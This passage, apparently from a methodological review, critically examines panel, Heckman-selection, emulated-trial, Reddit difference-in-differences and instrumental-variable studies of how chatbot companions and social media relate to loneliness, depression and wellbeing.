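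Loneliness predicted later chatbot use with both measures, but chatbot use predicted later loneliness with only one. In the social media panels, wellbeing often predicted later use weakly or not at all, so reverse causation looks like a bigger problem for chatbot research than for social media research.

### One question or a broader scale

Dunn's explanation for the difference between the two measures is that feelings of isolation come and go, while a person's sense of being socially connected is more stable, so she would expect a chatbot to affect isolation more (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). This is plausible, and it would mean that the harm is real but fairly shallow.

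Measurement error could produce the same pattern without any harm. Answers to a single question are usually noisier than scores on a scale with several questions, and a noisy measure of earlier loneliness controls for it poorly. Suppose that chatbot use has no effect, that true loneliness correlates at 0.75 from one survey to the next, and that loneliness and use correlate at 0.3. If the loneliness measure has a reliability of 0.9, a regression that controls for earlier loneliness will show a path of about 0.02 from use to later loneliness. With a reliability of 0.6, the path rises to 0.07. A random intercept does not solve this, because random error changes from survey to survey and so remains in the temporary departures that the model analyses.

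A scale with several questions about emotional isolation would help to decide between the two explanations. If Dunn is right, the path from use to isolation should still appear with the better measure. The path is significant with only one of the two existing measures, but that doesn't show that the two estimates differ. They could be quite close, with one just over the threshold for significance and the other just under it.

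Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Researchers doing exploratory work do not commit to an analysis in advance, so they may unintentionally settle on one that gives a result. Testing two measures also makes a false positive more likely. If chatbot use affected neither measure and the tests were independent, at least one test would be significant about 10% of the time.

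The surveys also asked about major events such as moving home, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. These events did not predict an increase in chatbot use by the next survey, even in the case of break-ups, which tended to be followed by a loss of social connection. This is some evidence against the idea that people usually turn to chatbots after a crisis, but the surveys were four months apart, so they could miss a faster response. If a woman's relationship ends in January and she starts confiding in ChatGPT in February, she will report both in the same survey, and her use need not rise further by the next one.

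The Japanese study of ChatGPT, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, gives less reason to worry about advice-seeking. At one point in time, asking questions and seeking advice were linked to loneliness and, through it, to lower wellbeing, but this link did not appear over six months. The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-lived. There may also have been no effect, and lonely people may ask for more advice. Programming was the only use linked to falling wellbeing over time, and loneliness played no part in that link. Because the study covered seven uses, this could easily be chance, or people who program more may have stressful jobs.

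One panel has a partly favourable result, but it is hard to rely on. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third, but also more anxious about dealing with people. These results come from the older cross-lagged model because the random-intercept model Hu tried did not converge. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Depression scores had nearly the same mean and spread in the second and third surveys, yet the share of students above the usual referral threshold rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

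### A year on Character.AI

The researchers behind *Living with AI Companions*, who include Robert Kraut of the HomeNet project, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured the intensity of use, companionship use, and self-disclosure, meaning how readily people tell chatbots personal things. For each of these they fitted two regressions:

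use at follow-up = *a* × use at baseline + controls + noise

wellbeing at follow-up = *p* × wellbeing at baseline + *b* × use at follow-up + *c* × use at baseline + controls + noise

The direct path from baseline use to later wellbeing is *c*. The indirect path is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the tendency of heavy users to remain heavy users and *b* is the link between use and wellbeing at follow-up. All figures below are in SDs, and "n.s." means not significant.

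| Type of use | Baseline use to later use (*a*) | Later use and later wellbeing (*b*) | Direct path (*c*) | Indirect path (*a* × *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.03 |
| Companionship, from people's own descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.02 |
| Companionship, from a list of purposes | 0.23 | −0.06 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.01 (n.s.) |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 (n.s.) | −0.04 (n.s.) | −0.02 |

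None of the direct paths was significant. Three indirect paths were, but they all depend on *b*, the association between use and wellbeing measured in the same survey. A woman might have a miserable spring, spend her evenings on Character.AI because of it, and then answer the follow-up survey. Her answers would make *b* more negative even if the chatbot did her no harm. Controlling for her wellbeing a year earlier does not help, because the miserable spring came later. The paper's subtitle says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing, which is misleading because the researchers measured both at the same time.

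The direct path provides a weak test of this reverse explanation. Suppose that unhappiness at follow-up increases use, and that use has no effect on wellbeing. Among people who use Character.AI equally heavily at follow-up, those who hardly used it a year earlier are then more likely to be using it because of recent unhappiness. Heavier baseline use would therefore go with *higher* wellbeing at the same level of current use, and *c* for intensity should be about +0.03, which would cancel the indirect path. The estimate was −0.03, but the confidence interval runs from −0.13 to +0.06, so the data are compatible with reverse causation alone.

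The direct and indirect paths add up to a total association of about −0.06 between baseline intensity and wellbeing a year later. Use came first here, but the association is close to the −0.07 that stable differences between people produced in the earlier invented example, where use had no effect. With only two waves, the researchers could not add a random intercept.

The researchers tried to address the timing problem by simulating chatbot use between the two surveys. They mixed each person's baseline and follow-up answers about use in different proportions, sometimes with added noise. The association with wellbeing stayed negative in every mixture, which they take as a sign of robustness. However, the mixtures contain no new information about what people did between the surveys. The association was also strongest when follow-up use had the most weight, and it weakened as baseline use got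 more. This pattern would appear if unhappiness drove current use, but also if chatbots had an effect that wore off quickly.

### Time with other people

The paper also argues that chatbots lower wellbeing by displacing human company. At follow-up, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others in person had higher wellbeing (coefficient 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.02.

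Lower in-person interaction accounts for only about 30% of the association between chatbot use and wellbeing for each of the three types of use, although the abstract says that it "mainly explained" the link. For intensity, the association that remained after the researchers accounted for time in person was −0.06, more than twice the part that ran through time in person. The remaining associations were no longer statistically significant, but that does not mean that time in person explains the other 70%.

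"Displacement" also implies that people once spent more time with others. The researchers asked about in-person time only at follow-up, so they could not tell a man who stopped seeing his friends after discovering Character.AI from one who had few friends to begin with. Their regression for in-person time also did not control for earlier wellbeing. The idea is reasonable, and measuring in-person time twice would be an easy way to test it.

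### People who stopped using it

About a quarter of the 439 people who returned (108) had stopped using the chatbots. The odds of continuing nearly doubled with each additional standard deviation of intensity at baseline, while companionship use and self-disclosure made no clear difference. The analysis of quitting did not include baseline wellbeing, so it cannot show whether unhappy users were more likely to leave.

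The researchers scored everyone who had quit as zero on all types of use. Self-disclosure runs from 1 to 7, and those who carried on averaged about 4.9, so the gap between them and the quitters would account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in self-disclosure scores. The full-sample result for self-disclosure therefore largely compares people who stopped with people who did not. Excluding the quitters made the negative association with wellbeing stronger, at −0.12 for both intensity and self-disclosure, so the way quitters were scored doesn't fully explain it.

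### Who came back for the second survey

Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return. The researchers could not contact most of them because about 60% of the original sample had left Prolific, the survey site. Of the roughly 480 people still on the site, 439 answered, a high response rate of about 91%.

The people who returned still differed from those who did not. Participants with one SD more intensity at baseline had about 37% lower odds of returning, and those with one SD higher wellbeing had about 27% lower odds. Single people were more likely to return, and men were less likely to than women. Experience on Prolific was by far the strongest predictor, with each additional SD of previously approved tasks doubling the odds.

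Attrition of this kind makes simple comparisons over time unreliable. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure includes all 1,182 participants and the second only the 439 who returned. Some of that drop must come from happier people leaving the sample.

Despite attrition, the regression coefficients could still be right if return depended only on things the regression already holds constant, such as baseline wellbeing and baseline intensity of use. The danger comes from changes in people's lives after the first survey. A heavy user who finds a job and a partner may become much happier and also stop answering surveys for money. If many heavy users leave for this reason, the remaining sample will make Character.AI look worse than it is. If heavy users who become depressed leave instead, the study will miss the harm.

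### The Heckman correction

The researchers tried to correct for such losses with a Heckman selection model, as in the first Character.AI survey. The method, named after the economist James Heckman, begins with a model of who returns. Suppose that a person answers the second survey if

*z* + *v* > 0

Here *z* is a score calculated from what the researchers measured at baseline, and *v* is everything else that affects whether the person returns. The method assumes that *v* follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.

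Among the people who did return, the average *v* is above 0, and it is higher for those who were less likely to return. It is 0.35 among returners with a predicted 80% chance of returning, who did not need strong unmeasured reasons to come back. It is 1.75 among returners with a predicted 10% chance, who must have had such reasons. This average is called the inverse Mills ratio, and it equals the height of the bell curve at *z* divided by the area to the left of *z*.

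The noise in the wellbeing regression may be correlated with *v*, perhaps because people whose lives are going badly have more time for surveys. If so, returners with a high inverse Mills ratio will have lower wellbeing than the regression predicts. The researcher adds the ratio to the regression as a control, and its coefficient measures how strongly the unmeasured reasons for returning are related to wellbeing.

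The ratio is almost a linear function of variables already in the regression unless the model of who returns includes a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with later wellbeing. The first Character.AI survey lacked such a variable. The 12-month study is better in this respect because its model of who returns includes the number of earlier Prolific tasks, which is not in the wellbeing regression.

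Earlier tasks may be connected with wellbeing in other ways, since someone who has completed thousands of paid surveys may be short of money or spend a lot of time at home. There is a hint of this in the results. The inverse Mills ratio had no significant link with wellbeing, but people with a higher ratio spent more time with others in person (0.15 to 0.18). People who take fewer surveys may get out more, which seems a more natural explanation than the literal one, that the unmeasured factors bringing people back to an online survey also go with a busier social life. Happier people were also less likely to return, which raises their ratio, and they may see more of their friends.

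The near-zero coefficient in the wellbeing regressions is mildly reassuring. But the method assumes that the unmeasured reasons for returning relate to wellbeing in the same way for everyone. If heavy users tend to leave when their lives improve and light users when their lives get worse, the two patterns could cancel out in the correction, even though both would make heavy use look more harmful.

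### Imitating a trial with survey data

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) instead used target trial emulation in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*. In this method, researchers first write down the randomised trial they would like to run: who could take part, what each group would do, how long the trial would last, which outcome they would measure and how they would analyse it. They then follow that plan as closely as they can with data on people who made their own choices.

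*Physical activity across mid-life and mortality outcomes in Australian women* shows why this approach is attractive. The researchers imagined a trial that would make some women aged 47 to 52 meet exercise recommendations for 15 years and stop others from doing so. Nobody could run that trial, so they compared women in an existing cohort who had met the recommendations with those who had not.

Writing the plan first prevents some mistakes, such as using information from after the start of follow-up to decide who belongs in which group. But people still aren't randomly assigned to the groups, so researchers have to adjust for differences between them and assume that they have measured everything important. An emulated trial is therefore a carefully organised observational study, and the word "trial" can mislead readers.

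Perlis and colleagues used three waves of a national survey from June 2024 to January 2025. Of 19,099 adults, 15.0% used generative AI several times a week or more at baseline. Only 3,109 people returned for follow-up. Frequent users then scored 0.18 points lower than the others on the 27-point depression scale, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to +0.59. The researchers also found no significant evidence that some groups of people were affected differently from others.

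The same team's survey of 20,847 adults had found more depression among daily users. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Emulated trial | One-off survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 2024 to January 2025 | April and May 2025 |
| Frequent users | AI several times a week or more | AI once a day, or several times a day |
| Comparison group | People who used AI less often or not at all | People who never used AI |
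| Purpose of use | Work, school and personal use together | All uses together, then each separately, with a link only for personal use |
| Difference in depression score | −0.18 (n.s.) | +1.08 for once a day, +0.86 for several times a day |

HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as saying that confounding may explain the earlier cross-sectional findings. That could well be right, since the emulated trial at least measured use before depression.

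But the two results conflict less than they seem to. In the one-off survey, 3,984 people used AI several times a week or more, and 1,832 of them used it less than daily. If those 1,832 were no more depressed than people who never used AI, the survey's coefficients imply that the whole group would score about 0.52 points higher than people who never used it. That difference lies inside the emulated trial's confidence interval, so the trial could have found no significant difference even if the survey's association were entirely causal.

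The upper end of its interval, 0.59 points, is about 0.09 SD, so general AI use is unlikely to have caused a large average harm over those months if the adjustments worked and the 16% who returned were not too unusual. But frequent users may have started long before the baseline survey, so their baseline depression scores may already have included any early effect.

The null result is weak evidence about the effects of companionship use. A programmer who asks for code every morning and a widower who talks to ChatGPT every night are both frequent users, and if there are many more programmers, even a substantial effect on widowers would hardly change the average. Looking for groups with different effects would require more detail about what people used AI for than "personal use". The groups would also be small, since about 15% of participants were frequent users, probably fewer than 500 people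 at follow-up.

### Replika users on Reddit

Researchers can use posts on the discussion site Reddit to follow people over time without asking them to complete a second survey. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in Reddit's main Replika forum. They used the date of each person's first post or comment in any of several Replika forums as the starting date, and collected what that person wrote anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

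They chose three comparison groups from people who posted in online forums: those who posted about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, those who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and those who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI assistants. The film and animal group had no natural starting date, so the researchers assigned its members dates with the same distribution as the Replika users' starting dates.

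Software then classified the posts. To detect loneliness, for example, it was trained to recognise phrases typical of a forum for lonely people, and it was about 90% accurate on test data. These outcomes measure how people write, which may differ from how they feel.

Yuan and colleagues first used propensity score matching to make the groups more alike. A propensity score is the predicted probability that someone belongs to the Replika group, given what is known about them beforehand. The predictors included how often people posted, their 500 most common words, and how often they already expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. Groups with the same score should have similar predictors on average, even though individuals may differ. The researchers divided the scores into 100 bands, discarded bands with too few people, and compared Replika users with others in the same band.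 This left 1,984 Replika users in 70 bands.

Matching can only balance what researchers observe. A recent bereavement that someone never mentioned on Reddit, for example, would not affect the matching score. Even on the observed predictors, the groups still differed by up to 0.23 SD after matching, just under the 0.25 that the researchers treated as acceptable.

They therefore added a second method, difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that lonely posts rise from 2.0% to 2.4% of everything Replika users write, and fall from 1.0% to 0.9% in a comparison group. The estimated effect is 0.4 − (−0.1), or 0.5 percentage points. Any fixed difference between the groups drops out, just as a person's average drops out of a fixed-effects regression. But the method relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same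 amount without Replika.

The results were mixed. Relative to all three comparison groups, Replika users wrote more posts expressing depression, suicidal thoughts and loneliness (the last by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points). They also wrote more about other people, which the researchers regard as a good sign. Anxiety rose relative to two of the groups. The tone of grief-related language became more pleasant relative to that of the other technology users, but not relative to that of people in the film and animal forums.

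The simple changes from the year before to the year after show where these results come from. The paper calls them mean differences, but its other figures imply that they are proportional changes:

| Type of language | Replika users | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude forums | Voice assistant forums | Film and animal forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +3% | −43% | −47% | −30% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | −19% | −10% | −17% |
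| Depression | +8% | +3% | +18% | −4% |

Lonely language barely increased among Replika users. The gap between them and the other groups is large because lonely language fell by a third to a half in those groups. Whether Replika did any harm therefore depends on whether its users would have had the same fall without it, and the reason for the fall is unclear. If the other groups were recovering from temporary problems while Replika users had long-standing ones, the parallel-trends assumption would fail and the gap would be wrongly attributed to Replika.

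The result for depression also depends on the unit. In proportional terms, depressive language rose less among Replika users than among voice assistant users. In percentage points, it rose more (by 1.83 points), which can happen when one group starts from a higher level. If two groups would have changed by the same percentage without Replika, they would usually have changed by different numbers of points, so the parallel trends assumption cannot normally hold in both units.

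### When the first post comes during a crisis

Some people will have used Replika for months before they first post in a Replika forum, and others post before they have tried it, so a first post doesn't reliably show when someone started using the app. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase a post from someone who was losing friends and struggling with loneliness, and who wanted to know whether Replika could help and was worth the cost.

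If a crisis leads people both to Replika and to the forum, its effects can be mistaken for the chatbot's. Suppose a man's relationship ends a month before his first post, and he writes unhappily for six months after the breakup. One of those months falls in the year before the post and five in the year after, so the analysis will show him getting worse after taking up Replika, even if the chatbot made no difference or helped him a little. If his worst months had all come before he posted, his recovery would have made Replika look beneficial.

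The researchers compared trends before the starting date, which is a sensible check on slow changes but is much less likely to detect a break-up a few days before someone downloads the app. The comparison groups do not solve this problem either, because people in the film and animal forums received their starting dates at random, and someone who posts about ChatGPT has less reason to do so during a crisis.

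The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, whose accounts suggest that people turn to chatbots both in crises and out of curiosity. One man who had lost his girlfriend chose a celebrity character who reminded him of her. Another interviewee had heard about Replika from friends and wanted to see what it was like. The interviews were not meant to show how common each reason is.

Using each person's first Replika forum post as the starting date creates another problem. The analysis counts that day as part of the "after" period, so all of the group's Replika forum posts fall in that period. People in these forums often discuss loneliness, including how Replika has relieved it, and software that looks for typical phrases could easily classify a grateful post about feeling less lonely as an expression of loneliness. Repeating the analysis without posts from the Replika forums would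 show how much this matters. Leaving out the months on either side of the first post would also reduce the influence of short crises, though not of long ones.

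## Instrumental variables and staggered rollouts in social media research

People choose when to join a Replika forum, and a crisis may prompt them to do so. Panel methods remove stable differences between people, but not reasons for joining at a particular time, such as a crisis. Economists studying social media have therefore looked for influences on use that people didn't choose, such as where a telephone company laid its cables decades ago or the order in which Facebook opened to American colleges.

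### The Wald ratio

Suppose two valleys are alike, except that only one has fast broadband. In the valley without it, 40% of adults use a social network and average life satisfaction is 7.20. In the valley with it, 60% use the network and the average is 7.16. If broadband affects satisfaction only by bringing people onto the network, the whole drop of 0.04 points must come from the extra 20% who joined. Their average loss is therefore

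−0.04 ÷ 0.20 = −0.20 points

This is the Wald ratio, the instrument's effect on wellbeing divided by its effect on use. The numerator is the intention-to-treat effect, which here is the effect of living in the valley with broadband, whether or not a person uses the network. The denominator is the first stage. When researchers have control variables or several instruments, they usually generalise the ratio with two-stage least squares, which predicts each person's use from the instruments and then relates wellbeing to the predicted use.

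The averages in the example come from three kinds of people:

| Adults | Share | Satisfaction without broadband | Satisfaction with broadband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the network either way | 40% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Never use it | 40% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Use it only if they have broadband | 20% | 7.2 | 7.0 |

A survey of the valley with broadband would find users at 7.33 and non-users at 6.90, which would make the network look beneficial. The Wald ratio recovers the loss of 0.20, but only for the people in the last row, whose use the instrument changed. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. The enthusiasts in the first row use the network in both valleys, so the ratio would be the same even if they gained or lost far more from it.

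An instrument must meet two main conditions. The first, relevance, is that it changes use, which researchers can check. A common rule of thumb is that the first-stage F statistic should be above 10. When the first stage is weak, the estimate is divided by a number close to zero, which turns small chance differences into large estimates.

The exclusion restriction is that the instrument affects wellbeing only through use. If broadband also changes satisfaction in some other way, the ratio equals the true effect plus that other change divided by the first stage. In the example, an extra benefit of 0.02 points from online shopping would add 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 0.10, and halve the estimated harm. With a first stage of 0.05 it would add 0.40, and the network would appear to make people happier. The same bias arises if the valleys differ in some other way that affects satisfaction. Researchers cannot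 prove from data on use and wellbeing that no such difference exists, so they have to argue that none does.

The ratio also assumes that the instrument does not push some people onto the network and others off it. Suppose broadband leads 20% of people to join, each losing 0.2 points of satisfaction, and another 10% to leave, each gaining 0.5. Average satisfaction rises by 0.01 points and use by 10 percentage points, so the ratio is +0.10, even though the network harms everyone whose use changed.

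### Broadband in the Italian regions

Sabatini and Sarracino studied Italy, using two 2008 measures of regional broadband coverage as instruments for the use of social networking sites: the share of each region's population who could get DSL, which carries the internet over copper telephone lines, and the share of the region's area without optical fibre. They pooled the 2010 and 2011 rounds of a national household survey of about 50,000 people.

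They defend these instruments by pointing to the telephone network. If the line between a house and the local exchange is longer than about 4.2 kilometres, it cannot carry fast internet. Length does not affect call quality, so the state telephone company ignored it, and the terrain largely determined how long the lines were. Where the copper was too long, providers had to bury new fibre, which is expensive in mountains. Coverage in 2008 therefore depended on terrain and the length of existing lines rather than on how happy people were.

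In a companion paper, *Online social networks and trust*, Sabatini and Sarracino (2015) add that Facebook had only 216,000 Italian subscribers in January 2008, so demand for social networks can hardly have determined which areas got broadband. They also note that Italy's rigid housing market makes it hard to move for a better connection. These are good answers to the worry that coverage depended on how happy residents already were.

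Sabatini and Sarracino found, in basic regressions that held friends and trust constant, that users of social networking sites were less satisfied than non-users by 0.057 standard deviations (SE 0.023), measured against the variation in satisfaction that the model left unexplained. When they used instrumental variables, the gap was 0.041 (SE 0.076) and no longer significant. They concluded that the original correlation was spurious.

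That conclusion is too strong. The estimate shrank by less than a third, while its standard error more than tripled. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.11, so it includes zero, the original association and a harm three times as large as that association. When they left out friends and trust, the estimate shrank further, from −0.041 to −0.012, but that interval also included the original figure. The instrumented results are inconclusive, and they don't support the headline of MIT Technology Review's *Evidence Grows That Online Social Networks Have Insidious Negative Effects* (2014), an article about the study.

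Even this precision is suspicious. In ordinary two-stage least squares, the standard error is inversely proportional to the correlation between use and the instruments' prediction of it. The reported F statistic of about 15, from two instruments and 16,921 people, implies a correlation of only about 0.04, so the standard error should be about 24 times as large as without instruments, or more than 0.5.

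The extra precision probably comes from the model's assumption that the unmeasured causes of use and of satisfaction jointly follow a bell curve. As with the Heckman correction, this assumption can produce an estimate even without a good instrument. Sabatini and Sarracino also ran a linear version without this assumption but did not print its results.

### What else differs between regions

Broadband lets people work from home, shop, watch films and look for jobs, all of which could affect life satisfaction. Sabatini and Sarracino assume that coverage affects wellbeing through social networks, chats, forums, newsgroups and similar communication. But their measure of use covers only social networks, so even if their assumption is right, some of the effect could come through the other forms of communication.

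Terrain is a problem too. The hills that made old telephone cables long also affect how far people live from a hospital, what work they can find and how many neighbours they have, even if the cables themselves had nothing to do with Facebook.

Sabatini and Sarracino acknowledge that providers may have favoured places with more people, money or education. They say this does not threaten their causal interpretation because broadband did not cause those characteristics. But a characteristic that affects both coverage and satisfaction is enough to create bias. If dense areas get broadband first and density also makes people less satisfied, coverage will correlate with lower satisfaction even if nobody uses the internet.

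Such problems are serious because the first stage is small. Their figures imply that 10 percentage points more DSL coverage went with at most about 3 percentage points more SNS use. If the same difference in coverage went with a difference of just 0.01 points in satisfaction for other reasons, a Wald ratio would be off by 0.01 ÷ 0.03, or a third of a point. Average satisfaction differed by as much as 0.9 points between regions, so differences of 0.01 points are easy to find.

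Regional fixed effects, which give each region its own average, would remove these differences, and Sabatini and Sarracino say their analysis includes them. However, each instrument has a single value per region, measured in 2008 and used for both survey years, so regional fixed effects would absorb the instruments completely and leave no first stage to estimate. The notes to the instrumented results list only socio-demographic and year controls, and the table also shows regional GDP per person. Presumably they left the regional effects out of these regressions or used broader areas such as North and South. Either way, the estimate must come from comparing regions.

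Italy has 20 regions, so a survey of 16,921 people contains only 20 different values of each instrument. People in the same region may also resemble each other in ways the controls miss. With about 850 respondents per region, a correlation of 0.01 between the unexplained parts of network use among people in the same region would reduce the F statistic from 15 to below 2. The paper does not describe an adjustment for similarity within regions.

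The sample is also less representative than the survey. The two rounds include 79,433 adults, but only 35,282 answered the question about social networks, apparently because it was only for internet users, and only 36,111 have a commuting time. The regressions include only people with both, which leaves out most pensioners and anyone offline. If broadband brings people online, it also affects who is in the sample.

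Another odd choice is to control for each respondent's type of internet connection. DSL coverage would increase SNS use mainly by giving people DSL, so it is unclear how regional coverage would still affect use once the regression compares DSL customers only with each other.

A puzzling first-stage result may be related. SNS use was higher where DSL coverage was greater, as expected, but also where more of the area lacked fibre. In the companion paper, Sabatini and Sarracino suggest that people in poorly connected areas may be keener to use social networks on whatever device they have. If so, better coverage leads some people to use social networks more and others less, and a Wald ratio can then have the wrong sign.

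With two instruments, researchers can test whether both imply the same effect. Sabatini and Sarracino say that this test supports their instruments, but their table reports a J statistic of 1,247.8, and the usual test with one extra instrument rejects agreement above 3.84. The figure may come from some other calculation, but as printed it contradicts the text. Even a pass would not have shown that the instruments were valid, since both depend on terrain and could be wrong in the same direction.

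### Friends, trust and the missing control for age

Sabatini and Sarracino used no instruments in their model that treats meeting friends and trust as consequences of SNS use. On the 0–10 satisfaction scale, its estimates combine as follows:

- SNS users met friends more often, by 0.59 steps on a seven-step scale. Each step went with 0.082 points more satisfaction, which gives +0.049.
- They were 2.7 percentage points less likely to say that most people can be trusted. Trusting people were 0.29 points more satisfied, which gives −0.008.
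- The remaining direct path was −0.056.

The sum is −0.015 points. Sabatini and Sarracino describe the overall effect as significantly negative, but the direct path alone has a standard error of about 0.028, so the total is indistinguishable from zero.

The table for this model lists no control variables, not even age. Young people use social networks more, and they probably see their friends more often, so age could account for much of the first path. It may account for the second as well. When Sabatini and Sarracino analysed trust in the same survey with age and other controls, SNS users were *more* likely to say that most people can be trusted.

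They then used the broadband instruments to estimate effects on trust. The figures below use the same kind of scale as the satisfaction estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Without instruments | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.06 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.08) |
| Most people can be trusted | +0.08 (0.02) | −0.57 (0.27) |
| A stranger would return a lost wallet | −0.04 (0.02) | −0.90 (0.10) |
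| A neighbour would return it | +0.02 (0.02) | −0.81 (0.08) |
| The police would return it | −0.04 (0.02) | −0.97 (0.07) |

According to the last row, joining a social network would raise the share of people who doubt that the police would return their wallet by about 27 percentage points. It is hard to believe that Facebook did this in two or three years, or that such a large effect would barely appear in estimates that don't use instruments. Differences between regions are a more likely explanation, since trust in neighbours and the police could easily vary across Italy for reasons much older than broadband.

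### The version published in 2017

Sabatini and Sarracino published the wellbeing study in the journal *Kyklos* in 2017, reporting that using social networking sites harms wellbeing both directly and by lowering trust. The abstract says they used instrumental variables, but it does not explain why the result differs from the one they had called spurious, or whether the data, controls or estimation method had changed.

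The earlier versions were already inconsistent. The abstract of the 2014 version says the negative correlation was "partially confirmed" after accounting for endogeneity, but the main text says the correlation disappeared. An abstract that Sabatini and Sarracino released in June 2014 mentions the broadband strategy and a negative overall effect, but not the instrumental-variable results.

The 2014 estimate depended so heavily on the model's assumptions that a different set of controls could have been enough to change the result. The two versions don't necessarily contradict each other, because a modest harm lies well inside the 2014 confidence interval. But if the published version still uses regional averages from 2008 as instruments, a significant coefficient is no more convincing than the enormous coefficients for trust.

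### Distance from a British telephone exchange

The argument about long copper lines applies to individual houses, and a regional average discards nearly all of that detail. *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto, Sabatini and colleagues, 2021) uses much smaller areas in Britain, where engineers laid out the telephone network in the 1930s. It calculates the distance from the local exchange to the centre of each small census area, which contains about 650 households on average, and matches it to panel surveys that followed people from 1997 to 2017.

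The surveys began before broadband, so the researchers could check whether people near an exchange had already been changing differently from people further away. They found no such difference, and civic and political participation near exchanges began to fall behind only after broadband spread. From 2005 to 2017, living 1.8 kilometres (one standard deviation) closer to the exchange made people 4.7% less likely to take part in civic organisations and 7.8% less likely to take part in volunteering associations. It had no significant effect on relationships with friends.

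This design is much stronger than a comparison of 20 regions because two areas a few kilometres apart share a climate, a job market and usually a hospital, and the panel removes stable differences between them. Some doubt remains, since exchanges may tend to be in town centres, which may have changed in other ways after 2005.

Geraci and colleagues report an intention-to-treat effect, the effect of living where the internet is faster, so they do not have to assume that broadband works only through social networks or any other single activity. But this means the study cannot separate the effect of Facebook from that of Netflix. It also examines participation and friendships, so it doesn't show whether anyone became less happy.

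Their comparison with Germany suggests that the effect of internet use depends on what people do online. An earlier study used a technical mistake in East Germany, where the authorities had installed glass-fibre lines that turned out to be incompatible with DSL. According to Geraci and colleagues, it found no significant effect of internet use on social capital. They suggest the British and German results differ because British users went online more for shopping and private entertainment, while Germans more often kept in touch with people and took part in community affairs. If they are right, broadband has effects through shopping and entertainment, but the exclusion restriction in the Italian study assumes that it has effects only through social networks.

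### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

To measure the effect of Facebook, a researcher needs something that changed access to Facebook alone. Its early expansion comes close. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted one college after another and required users to have an email address from an admitted college. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

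In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) collected the dates on which 775 colleges got Facebook. They used published dates for the first 100 and archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed new colleges, for the rest. They combined the dates with a national health survey of college students that ran twice a year from spring 2000 to spring 2008 and received more than 430,000 responses.

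Their main outcome is an index of poor mental health. It covers treatment for depression and symptoms of depression (such as hopelessness and suicidal thoughts), anxiety, and eating disorders. In a separate survey of more than 500 students, the index correlated at 0.66 with the PHQ-9 depression scale.

Braghieri and colleagues use a difference-in-differences analysis to compare colleges that had just received Facebook with colleges whose access stayed the same. Facebook's arrival worsened the mental health index by 0.085 SD, with a confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. They estimate that this corresponds to a 2 percentage point increase in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. This effect is about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health.

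The rollout order was not random. Facebook opened first at selective colleges, whose students came from richer families and already had worse mental health. These fixed differences cancel out, and the researchers found no sign that the colleges' trends differed in the semesters before Facebook arrived. Allowing each group of colleges its own linear trend reduced the estimate only slightly, to 0.077.

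A staggered rollout creates a further problem, because colleges that already have Facebook can serve as the comparison group for those that have just received it. Suppose Facebook worsens mental health by 0.05 SD in the first semester and 0.15 in the second. College A gets it in spring and college B in autumn. Between spring and autumn, B worsens by 0.05 and A by a further 0.10. Comparing the two would suggest that Facebook improved mental health at B by 0.05, although it harmed students at both colleges. Braghieri and colleagues repeated the analysis with four newer methods that exclude these comparisons, and all four showed harm that grew over time. Effects could be estimated for only two semesters after the one in which Facebook arrived, because after that there were no colleges without Facebook left to compare.

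Perhaps the best check compares students surveyed at the same college in the same semester. In early spring 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had been exposed to Facebook for one semester, and a final-year student for more than three. Older students may differ from younger ones anyway, so the check tests whether the gap between them depends on how long each group had access. It did, and longer exposure went with worse mental health. Another change across the whole college, such as a rise in tuition fees, cannot explain the result unless it harmed older students more.

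Two findings weigh against the possibility that students had become more willing to admit to problems. They skipped no fewer of the mental health questions after Facebook arrived, and they did not report more drug use, sexual assaults or eating disorders, which also carry stigma. The researchers prefer the explanation that students compared themselves unfavourably with other students. The effect was larger among those who lived off campus or had credit card debt, and students came to believe that their peers drank more, although reported drinking changed much less.

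Some weaknesses remain. Colleges chose whether to take part in the survey and could drop out, and the average response rate was 37%. The survey did not ask about Facebook, so the researchers knew whether a student's college had access but not whether the student used it. When they did not know when a college got access, they assumed autumn 2005, though leaving those colleges out did not change the conclusion.

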